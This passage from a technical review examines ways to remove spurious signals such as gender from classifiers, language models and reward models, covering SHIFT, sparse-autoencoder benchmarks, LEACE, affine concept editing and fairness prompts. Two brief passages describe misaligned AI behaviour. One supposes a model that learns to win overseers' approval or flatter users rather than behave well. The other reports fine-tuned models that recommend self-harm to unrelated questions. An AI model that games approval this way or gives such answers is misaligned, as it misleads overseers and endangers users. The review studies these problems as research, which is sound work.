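2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same training data, with those features still ablated.

For the second step, the researchers used Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages of general text in which a feature is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They removed one feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They removed 55 of the 67 features. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, they removed 43 of 46.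 They kept some Gemma features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text because they couldn't interpret them, even though such features can have large effects.

Their results on the balanced set are below, in per cent. The gender columns show how often the classifier labels a woman a nurse or a man a professor. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50% in those columns.

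| | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
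| Features selected by gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement depends on which features are removed. To test the human judgement, the researchers also ablated the same number of features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, which SHIFT doesn't use. On Pythia, the person's choices matched this selection on average and did better in the worst group. On Gemma, they did somewhat worse. The selection by labels isn't a strict upper limit, because some features that predict gender may also help identify the profession.

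Retraining adjusts only the final step of the classifier and uses the same ambiguous set that produced the bias. If the ablation had left gender easy to detect, the classifier could have learned to use it again, but the gender score stayed close to 50%. Retraining mattered much more for Gemma than for Pythia. Ablation alone accounted for 26.6 of the 31.2 points that Pythia gained in accuracy, but only 8.3 of Gemma's 27.3. Removing 43 of the 46 features that drove the Gemma classifier damaged it, so it had to learn to use what was left.

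The last row shows results for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT with retraining comes within three percentage points of them on every measure, which is a strong result for a method that had no examples of male nurses or female professors.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the SAE was necessary by deleting neurons instead. Essentially none of the neurons were interpretable, so a person couldn't choose which to delete. Even when the researchers used the balanced set to choose them, accuracy reached only 75.5% on Pythia and 65.1% on Gemma, because the neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession.

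A method that takes less work did better. It uses a list of 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage" and "tenure", and gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography's activation and the activation for each word. This scored 83.3% on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma, where it beat SHIFT without retraining by 14 points. Someone has to list what the classifier should use, instead of recognising which features are irrelevant, as SHIFT requires.

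### Deleting the words instead

The most damaging criticism of the experiment is that an even simpler method works as well. Critics deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a classifier normally on the ambiguous set. The classifier scored 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% in its worst group, slightly above SHIFT with retraining.

They also found that 10 of the 55 deleted features accounted for most of the effect. These 10 came from the embedding, the first step of a language model, which looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. The model has not yet taken any context into account at that step, so deleting a feature there is much like deleting words.

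| What is removed (Pythia) | Accuracy on the balanced set | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| All 55 features, with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported much the same pattern in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, with 86% for the embedding features alone and 84% for the later ones alone.

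The comparison is slightly unfair to SHIFT because the classifier that scored 93.7% used activations from the model's layer 1. With layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting the gendered words gave 86.5%. Marks and colleagues had picked layer 4 because it did best on held-out ambiguous data, and someone with only that data would need another reason to prefer layer 1. But the critics also trained a classifier on only the embeddings of a different model, and it scored 92.7% after they deleted the gendered words. The task barely requires a language model, because nurses and professors use such different vocabularies that a classifier can tell them apart by averaging over the words.

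Deleting words doesn't remove every trace of gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict it about two-thirds of the time after a similar deletion. The remaining clues are probably much weaker than the clues to profession, so using them would do little to improve a classifier trained on these two jobs. They might matter more if the two professions were more alike.

Samuel Marks, first author of the SHIFT paper, has accepted the main criticism that someone with the same resources can match SHIFT on this task by deleting words. He says the experiment showed that the method works as intended, since ablating the features removed enough information that retraining didn't bring the bias back, but not that it beats simpler methods. He thinks people underrate the importance of that comparison.

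Marks doubts the defence that there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on tasks where word deletion obviously will. SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion does. He sees very weak evidence against this in the results without embedding features. Deleting the 45 later features raised accuracy considerably, and the Gemma experiment used no embedding features at all. But later features can also track particular words, so this doesn't settle the matter, and Marks says only tests on other tasks can.

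He does claim that SHIFT has one advantage over deleting gendered words, which requires already knowing that gender is the problem. Inspecting features can expose a confound that nobody had listed. This is important in principle. Zech and colleagues noticed their scanner with inverted colours only by looking through the images, and a list of influential features would give researchers a more systematic place to look. But the biography experiment didn't test this, because the people who judged the features had built the ambiguous set themselves and knew that gender was the confound. A proper test would give the features to inspectors who didn't know what was wrong with the data, and count how often they found it.

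The critics also want tasks where no list of words would work. For example, a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, might favour answers that are correct or answers that flatter the user. Marks and colleagues had a similar case in mind when they proposed SHIFT. If human overseers approve of all the desirable behaviour in the training examples and no other, nobody can tell from the labels whether a model has learned to behave well or to win approval. Inspectors would then have to distinguish features for much subtler concepts than "she" and "nurse".

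### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

Most later work has used the experiment to compare SAEs, on the reasoning that a better SAE should separate gender from profession more cleanly. Karvonen and colleagues automated it for this purpose in 2024, and called the result spurious correlation removal. The score is

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

where each A is accuracy on the balanced set: after ablation, before ablation, and for a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means the ablation achieved nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, on Pythia.

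A benchmark that needed a person to read dozens of features for every SAE would be too slow. Karvonen and colleagues tried two replacements for the human judge. The first is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is given five passages that activate a feature and five words the feature promotes, then rates how closely the feature relates to each of several named concepts. The benchmark ablates influential features that the model rates as unrelated to the profession. The model's agreement with human labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the researchers had used 60 hand-labelled examples to improve the model's instructions. The model also tended to miss real connections, and missing a feature's connection to the profession would lead the benchmark to delete part of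 the intended signal.

The second replacement is a probe trained on gender labels. The benchmark takes the difference between a feature's average strength in biographies of women and of men, multiplies it by how strongly the feature pushes the probe towards an answer, and ablates the features with the largest results. This takes seconds, and the benchmark's scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the probe the standard version in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs.

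That may be a reasonable trade-off for ranking SAEs. But the probe needs gender labels, which SHIFT was meant to do without, and it can only find a confound that someone has already named. Choosing features with the probe is the automated equivalent of the "selected by gender labels" row in the table of SHIFT's results. The language model needs no gender labels, but it only rates concepts on a list, whereas a person reading the same passages might notice something unexpected about the data. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled tests cover only a small part of what language models represent, and that the suite doesn't capture what researchers learn by studying features by hand.

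The benchmark doesn't require the deleted signal to be a confound. On Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that classifiers trained on the ambiguous data relied mostly on profession, so there was little gender bias to remove. Marks and colleagues had deliberately chosen the layer where their Gemma classifier generalised worst. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test by deleting the profession features and measuring how much better the classifier became at identifying gender. Its accuracy on gender rose from 64% to as much as 83%, while its accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65%. This is a sensible way to measure how well an SAE separates two concepts, but it also shows that the technique will remove whichever signal a person selects.

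Chanin (2026), who had also worked on *SAEBench*, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the benchmark doesn't measure the quality of SAEs well either. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin created artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them and added a perfect SAE that used the known features. With 10 features ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35. The correlation between the benchmark's score and the SAEs' true quality was 0.65 with 10 features ablated, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so with many ablations the better SAEs tended to score worse. On Gemma, an SAE's score sometimes fell as it trained longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the benchmark.

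This is a problem for papers that rely on the score, such as *Aligned Training* (2026), which uses it to support a new way of training SAEs. We can conclude less from it about SHIFT, because a person might find and delete the right features with a poor SAE or miss them with an excellent one. But it means that years of rising scores wouldn't show that SHIFT was getting better at removing bias.

### Harder tasks and scattered features

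The automated version has had mixed results on tasks other than telling professors from nurses. Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy from 63% to 88% in telling architects from journalists, using the best of the Pythia SAEs they tried. They also replicated their main findings on Amazon reviews, where the two signals are the product's category and whether the review is positive. Marks has suggested using the reviews to compare SHIFT with word deletion.

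Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, got far weaker results. They combined eight SAEs for Pythia-70M, ablated the 20 features most associated with gender, and compared this with a single larger SAE. These are the scores by the formula above:

| Professions | Single larger SAE | Eight SAEs trained separately | Eight SAEs trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
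| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Even the best score closes less than 7% of the gap, on the same pair of professions and the same language model for which SHIFT closed 86%. For the SHIFT result, Marks and colleagues deleted 55 features from many parts of the model and used SAEs trained on about 20 times as much text. The design of the SAE also matters. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% accuracy on professors and nurses with a single SAE of a newer type, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. The low scores therefore show that deleting features can fail almost completely on the easiest task in the literature, but not that the method can't work.

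Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the separately trained SAEs did worst because each of the eight learns its own version of similar features. There may be many more than 20 features that carry gender, and if only some are deleted, the others still carry it. Large single SAEs can have a related problem, in which one broad concept splits into many narrow ones. In *SAEBench*, most types of SAE got worse at isolating a concept as the number of features grew, even when the researchers varied how many they ablated. The exception was a type called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features in nested groups.

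Two studies of images and video found similar redundancy, though neither tried to remove a confound. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features one at a time in an aircraft classifier, and the predicted aircraft never changed. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated the 50 features that mattered most to a video action classifier. With a standard SAE, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 19.1% to 16.3%. Other ways of training the SAE concentrated the information in fewer features, which made the classifier more sensitive to their removal.

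There is also a risk of deleting the wrong features, because a gender probe may pick out some that the classifier doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes features that a probe can detect from those that the model uses by ablating equal numbers of features that a probe picks out, features that the model's output is sensitive to, and random features. SHIFT's first step selects features by their effect on the classifier, but the standard benchmark loses this advantage by selecting them with a gender probe.

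Redundancy is a bigger problem for a human inspector than for an automated test. If gender is spread over several hundred features, each with a small effect, many will fall below the threshold for inspection, and lowering the threshold gives the inspector more features to read. Someone who already has gender labels can avoid this by looking for a direction that those features share and removing it from the activation in one step.

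## Erasing a concept's direction from a model's activations

The usual way to find such a direction is to compare averages. A researcher runs the model on texts about women and texts about men, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = average activation for women − average activation for men

Differences unrelated to gender should be about equally common in both groups of texts, so they cancel out. Scaling d to length 1 gives the direction u. The position of an activation v along u is a single number, its projection ⟨v, u⟩, which is computed by multiplying v and u entry by entry and adding the products.

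Any other difference between the groups also ends up in d. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 2 for women and 0 for men, and the second is 4 for nurses and 0 for professors. In a balanced set, d is (2, 0), which reflects only gender. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, the second number averages 3.6 for women and 0.4 for men, so d is (2, 3.2) and reflects profession more than gender. In the ambiguous set, d is (2, 4), and erasing it would give a female nurse and a male professor identical activations.

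The direction therefore has to come from data in which gender varies independently of the intended signal. SHIFT was designed to work without such data. The data can come from outside the task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took directions for race and gender from short artificial scenarios and used them to edit models that were screening real résumés.

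### What the early methods guarantee

The simplest way to erase a direction is to subtract an activation's projection along it, which sets the projection to zero:

v′ = v − ⟨v, u⟩u

Researchers first erased a concept's direction from the embeddings of single words, using pairs such as "he" and "she" to find the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the gender information survived. They took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with either gender before the edit and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them. It correctly predicted the gender association of 88.9% of the other 4,000, compared with 98.3% when using the unedited embeddings. The edited embedding of "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

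Iterative nullspace projection removes many directions instead of one. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers representing a word, and erased the direction it used. They then trained a new classifier on what was left and erased its direction too, repeating this for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

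Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, erased a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages. This kept linear classifiers from detecting the concept about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection did, and it disturbed the relations between other words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. No linear classifier can recover gender if, and only if, the average activation is the same for both groups. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, so if the average activations are equal, its average scores are equal too. It then can't achieve a lower loss, by any of the standard measures, than a rule that gives everyone the same score. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little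 as possible:

v′ = v − W⁺PW(v − m)

Here m is the average of all the activations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that differs between the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies, using activations from the language model BERT. LEACE reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting occupations only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. The bias did not return when Marks and colleagues retrained their classifier after SHIFT, though their task was easier, with only two professions.

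The gap in true positive rates can return even though no linear classifier can recover gender, because the guarantee concerns averages over the whole dataset, while the rates compare men and women within one occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender could be hidden in the dataset overall but still detectable among the nurses, and they adapted their method to erase gender within one profession at a time. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that the erased concept can also leak when a classifier chooses among more than two labels, because its predictions can together reveal it.

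### Erasing a signal that goes with the label

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about an erased signal remains among images with the same diagnosis, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the signal to erase was the presence of a chest tube. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear classifier detected the tube no better than chance on the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues then gave classifiers the diagnosis and compared new images that shared it. The better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier ranked an image with a tube above one without 77.1% of the time, compared with 87.0% before the erasure. The linear classifier alone did so 60.6% of the time.

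The erasure also lowered a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs, from 90.7% to 73.1% by the same measure. Collapsed lungs that doctors had treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones.

He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the signal and the label are associated. Suppose a linear score depends only on the diagnosis and averages s points higher for images with a collapsed lung. The average score for images with a tube is then (0.88 − 0.11) × s, or 0.77s, higher than for images without one. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal, so either s is zero and the score is useless, or the score depends on the tube in some way other than through the diagnosis. The argument that full erasure forces a model to select people from both groups at equal rates rests on similar reasoning.

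Their alternative equalises the averages separately among images with and without a collapsed lung. The diagnostic score recovered to 86.5%, and the tube was about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as it was after LEACE. But the method needs examples of all four combinations of tube and diagnosis, so it can't help with the ambiguous set, which has only two.

The restriction to linear classifiers matters little when only a linear final step uses the edited activation, as in the biography classifier. It matters much more inside a language model, whose later layers are nonlinear. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure offer only limited guarantees. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erased a concept gradually and tracked how much useful information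 was lost with it. They found that the loss was smaller for more capable models, whose activations separate concepts better. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

### Affine concept editing

Affine concept editing moves every activation to the same point between the two groups. Karvonen and Marks, who credit the method to Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, carry it out as follows for each attribute and at each layer of the model:

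1. **Group means.** Run the model on inputs for each group and average the activations over all the tokens. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. **Scaled direction.** Divide each entry of r₊ − r₋ by the standard deviation σ of that entry, plus 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
3. **Midpoint.** Project both averages onto u and take the number halfway between them: b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩).
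4. **Shift.** When the model is in use, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

To remove race and gender together, they compute both shifts from the original activation and subtract their sum. They do this for every token at every layer.

For example, if each activation has two numbers and u is (1, 0), the projection is the first number. If the group averages have projections of 2 and −1, the midpoint is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The activation (1.8, 3) has a projection 1.3 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.3 × (1, 0) and gives (0.5, 3). Zero-ablation, the simple erasure described earlier, would give (0, 3). Both edits leave the second number unchanged and set the first to the same value for every activation, which is 0.5 for this edit and 0 for zero-ablation.

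Moving both groups' averages to their midpoint does less damage than moving them to zero because the midpoint stays within the range that later layers normally receive. If two groups of equal size have averages of 2 and −1, moving both to 0.5 shifts each by 1.5, which is 2.25 when squared. Moving them to zero gives a slightly larger average squared shift of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. But zero has no special meaning in most activations. If the averages were 102 and 99, the squared shift to the midpoint would still be 2.25, while the average squared shift to zero would be over 10,000.

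*LEACE* proves that, in general, the least disturbing target is the average of all the activations, which is the midpoint between the groups if they are equally large. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that zero-ablation is the least disturbing linear erasure if the activations average zero and vary equally in every direction. SHIFT could use zero for a different reason. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so zero is its normal value.

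In preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, zero-ablation worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest this may be because Gemma-3's activations are exceptionally large. The midpoint edit kept the Gemma-3 models working, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 12B model lost 3.7 percentage points and the 27B model lost 1.1. Gemma-2 and Mistral lost less than half a point.

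Karvonen and Marks found that scaling the direction also reduced the damage to Gemma-3, but scaling loses the guarantee against linear classifiers. For example, if the group averages differ by (3, 3) and the second number varies three times as much as the first, the scaled direction is proportional to (3, 1), and the averages still differ by (−0.6, 1.8) after the shift. A linear classifier could use that difference, so only test results can justify this version.

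### Removing directions during training

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a way to try to stop a model from learning to use the confound, whereas affine editing changes a model that already has. Researchers erase a direction on every training example, so a change in the weights that relies on that direction can't reduce the model's errors, and the model has to fit the labels in some other way. Retraining after SHIFT works on the same principle, but it adjusts only the classifier's final step.

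The researchers find candidate directions with an SAE or with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which activations vary most. For this step they use only the training data or a fine-tuned model's answers to general prompts. A person then inspects the candidates and chooses which to erase.

Two kinds of task had a confound in all the training data. In the first, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but a link between gender and profession also predicted the answer. In the second, each example contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. The researchers tested the models on data where the correlation was reversed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models followed the confound on the pronoun task and on most pairs of questions.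 Erasing the unwanted directions during training raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and directions from SAEs worked better than principal components.

The method failed on some pairs, including one that combined a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers struggled to find features specific to one of these closely related grammatical concepts. This limitation is serious because a confound may be just as closely related to the intended signal.

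The method also helped with a problem that has no simple confound. Models fine-tuned to write code with security holes sometimes go on to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. Principal components worked better here, reducing harmful answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, while both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples didn't explain the improvement, and erasing random directions achieved less.

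The researchers acknowledge that adding examples of the desired behaviour would probably work better where they are available. They also point out that erasing one concept doesn't determine what the model learns instead. The model may use traces of the concept that the erasure missed, or learn another unwanted rule.

### Whether bias can go while recognition stays

A model may need to recognise demographic groups for tasks such as handling names in translation, even if it should ignore them when judging applicants. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablating SAE features could reduce stereotyping without damaging recognition. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to label each one. Lists of names tested whether the model could recognise race or gender, while lists of professions tested for stereotypes, since a profession doesn't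 determine a person's race or gender.

Shan and Mueller chose the features to ablate in two main ways. Attribution picks those with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, as SHIFT does. Correlation picks those whose strength goes up or down with a demographic label. They measured bias by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the answers match a reference distribution and grows as they depart from it. For race and gender, the reference was an equal share for each group. These are some of the results, as percentage changes from the unedited model:

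| Features ablated | Bias in professions | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, picked by both methods | over +95% in the worst case | little change |
| Race, by correlation on professions | little change | −14.5% |

The 6.1% reduction in divergence in the first row is small. If the model assigned 90% of professions to one gender, the reduction would lower that share to about 89%. The ablation changed nothing for nearly every individual profession. Its effect on racial bias was much larger but uneven, with bias falling for sheriffs, engineers and developers and rising for janitors and carpenters.

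Ablation also backfired when the model had to assign each profession a level of education. The reference here was US employment statistics, because some jobs require more education than others. Removing the attribution features increased the bias by 75.5%. The model defaulted to a common answer, "Bachelor's degree", for every teacher, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". The attribution features had apparently helped it tell professions apart. Removing the correlation features instead reduced the education bias by 30.7%, but increased race bias by about 3%.

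Shan and Mueller show that some ablations reduce bias with little harm to recognition. Their conclusion that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms is too strong, since they also describe race bias as deeply entangled with the recognition of race. The best method for one attribute was also harmful for another. They could discover this only because they had a way to measure the bias, which someone with only an ambiguous set would not have.

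### Formatting in reward models

Reward models have a different confound, formatting. They tend to give higher scores to answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when a plainly formatted answer is more accurate. Models trained on these scores can learn to favor formatting over accuracy.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed SAE features associated with formatting, without retraining the reward model. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain. They ranked features by how much stronger they were in the formatted answers and how consistent this difference was across pairs, then set the top 10 to zero. Most of the leading candidates were in the model's early layers, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold type.

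They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. The better answer has the more attractive formatting in the easy cases, and the worse answer has it in the hard ones. In the normal cases, both have the same formatting. They compared SteerRM with subtracting a plain direction, the average difference between formatted and plain activations. These are the averages over the six models:

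| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Plain direction subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

SteerRM raised scores on the hard cases by 7.3 points and lowered them by about one point on the normal ones, so it did little harm to the models' ability to judge content. Scores on the easy cases fell, as expected when a model loses a helpful shortcut. But most of the bias remained. A model unaffected by presentation would score about the same in all three columns, and the gap between easy and hard cases only shrank from about 42 points to 30.

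Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of the plain direction to entanglement, meaning that it contains information about quality as well as formatting, and conclude that effective debiasing requires splitting activations into SAE features. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because they subtracted the same full vector from every activation, whether or not the answer had formatting. If formatted answers have a projection of 2 and unformatted ones −1, subtracting 3 moves them to −1 and −4. They are still 3 apart, and the unformatted answers are now outside the normal range. A midpoint edit would have moved both to 0.5. In two of the six models, the subtraction seems to have reversed the bias. Skywork, one of the two, scored 20.8% in the easy cases and 81.5% in the hard ones, as if it now favoured unformatted answers. The experiment shows that subtracting a constant is a bad way to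 remove a confound, but Sun and colleagues didn't test the projection or midpoint methods.

Deleting the features that Sun and colleagues had found in Skywork also reduced the bias in the other five models, but sometimes made them much less accurate in normal cases, where formatting gives neither answer an advantage. In a model called Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% in the hard cases but fell from 73.8% to 63.4% in the normal ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu may use these features to assess how clear or well structured an answer is, in which case deleting them also removed part of the intended signal.

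## Telling the model in words to ignore a signal

Editing activations requires access to a model's internals, which the users of most commercial models don't have. They can still write instructions. A hiring manager, for example, might tell the model to ignore each applicant's gender. Developers can also put instructions into the training examples, but these tell the model to use the confound, so that it doesn't learn to use it without being told to.

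### Asking for a fair decision

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compiled 70 scenarios in which a model gives a yes-or-no answer about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. "Yes" is always the answer the person would want. The researchers varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 prompts, then compared how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" for each group. In some settings, Claude 2.0 favoured some groups and disfavoured others. Both effects shrank significantly when the researchers added instructions such as not to discriminate or to ignore the person's demographic details.

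Equal treatment of groups is only one way to judge such an instruction. One can also ask whether the model decides as it would have decided without the information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured both on 65 scenarios adapted from Anthropic's. They wrote eight versions of each, for two genders and four races, and a blinded version that left out race and called the person "they". For every version they recorded the log odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". These are the average distances between a model's answers with the information and its answers to the blinded versions:

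| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only the redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The first three instructions reduced the differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people and Qwen still favoured women. But every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Part of this shift was a general drift towards "yes" for all groups, and part was overcorrection. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men of every race. When told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by almost three times as much as it had favoured men.

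The distances may matter less in practice than their size suggests. A shift of 3.85 changes the odds by a factor of about 47, but it would lower a 99.99% probability of "yes" only to 99.5%. Such a shift changes the decision only when the model was closer to undecided.

Christian and Mazor found that the models did much better if they could consult a copy of themselves that had never seen the information. They gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy and reading its answer. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly redacted prompt, the models mostly followed it. When the models had to choose whether to use the tool, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when told only not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 failed to remove gendered pronouns from a third of its messages to the copy, and Qwen from 78%. The successful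 version is a form of redaction, since the copy never receives the information.

### Rewording the question

The wording of the question affects bias too. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same stereotype, but a model may reject one and accept the other. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) call the difference in measured bias between a positive and a negative wording the framing disparity. They rewrote Anthropic's scenarios so that "no" became the favourable answer, as when a question asks whether to reject an applicant instead of whether to accept one. Gemma-3 12B favoured non-binary people over men by 0.215 in log odds with the positive wording, but favoured men by 0.247 with the negative one, so an audit that used only one wording would have missed the reversal.

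They then tried existing fairness prompts, including plain instructions to treat groups equally, on eight models. The prompts generally lowered the average bias on standard tests but often left the gap between wordings in place. On the decision scenarios, they sometimes made matters worse.

Their own method has three stages:

1. The model answers the question, then rewrites it with the opposite framing.
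2. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently.
3. It revises its first answer according to the guideline.

The method takes four calls to the model per question. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, it cut average bias by 93% and framing disparity by 92%. Much of the benefit seems to come from asking the model to revise its answer, which alone reduced Llama-3.1 8B's bias score on disability from 6.98 to 1.54. The guideline brought it to 0.51 and the reframing to 0.17. On gender, the full method still left about two-thirds of the framing disparity. All the BBQ questions in this experiment had "unknown" as the correct answer, so a prompt that makes a model more cautious will score well on them. Such caution is less useful to an employer who has to choose somebody, although Lim and colleagues report improvements on the decision scenarios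 as well.

### A fairness statement in simulated hiring

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. In some runs they added a typical corporate statement, telling the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. In others they asked the model to give reasons, and in a third set they did both.

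Without these additions, the models were on average 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women slightly less pay. Neither addition reliably reduced the bias, and sometimes the bias grew. Asking for reasons also made the models stricter with everyone, cutting the hiring rate by 34% to 40% when they already had the fairness statement.

The experiment, from a 2024 thesis, used models as old as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Its measure of bias is also crude because it is based on one minus a p-value, which indicates how confidently one can detect a difference between groups but not how large the difference is. With thousands of answers per group, a prompt could halve a pay gap and barely change the score. Still, anti-bias prompts can also fail on newer models. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details about the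 employer can stop them from working.

### Stereotypes that form during the task

People who tell a model to ignore gender assume that it already associates something with gender. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that models can also acquire a bias about made-up groups while they work.

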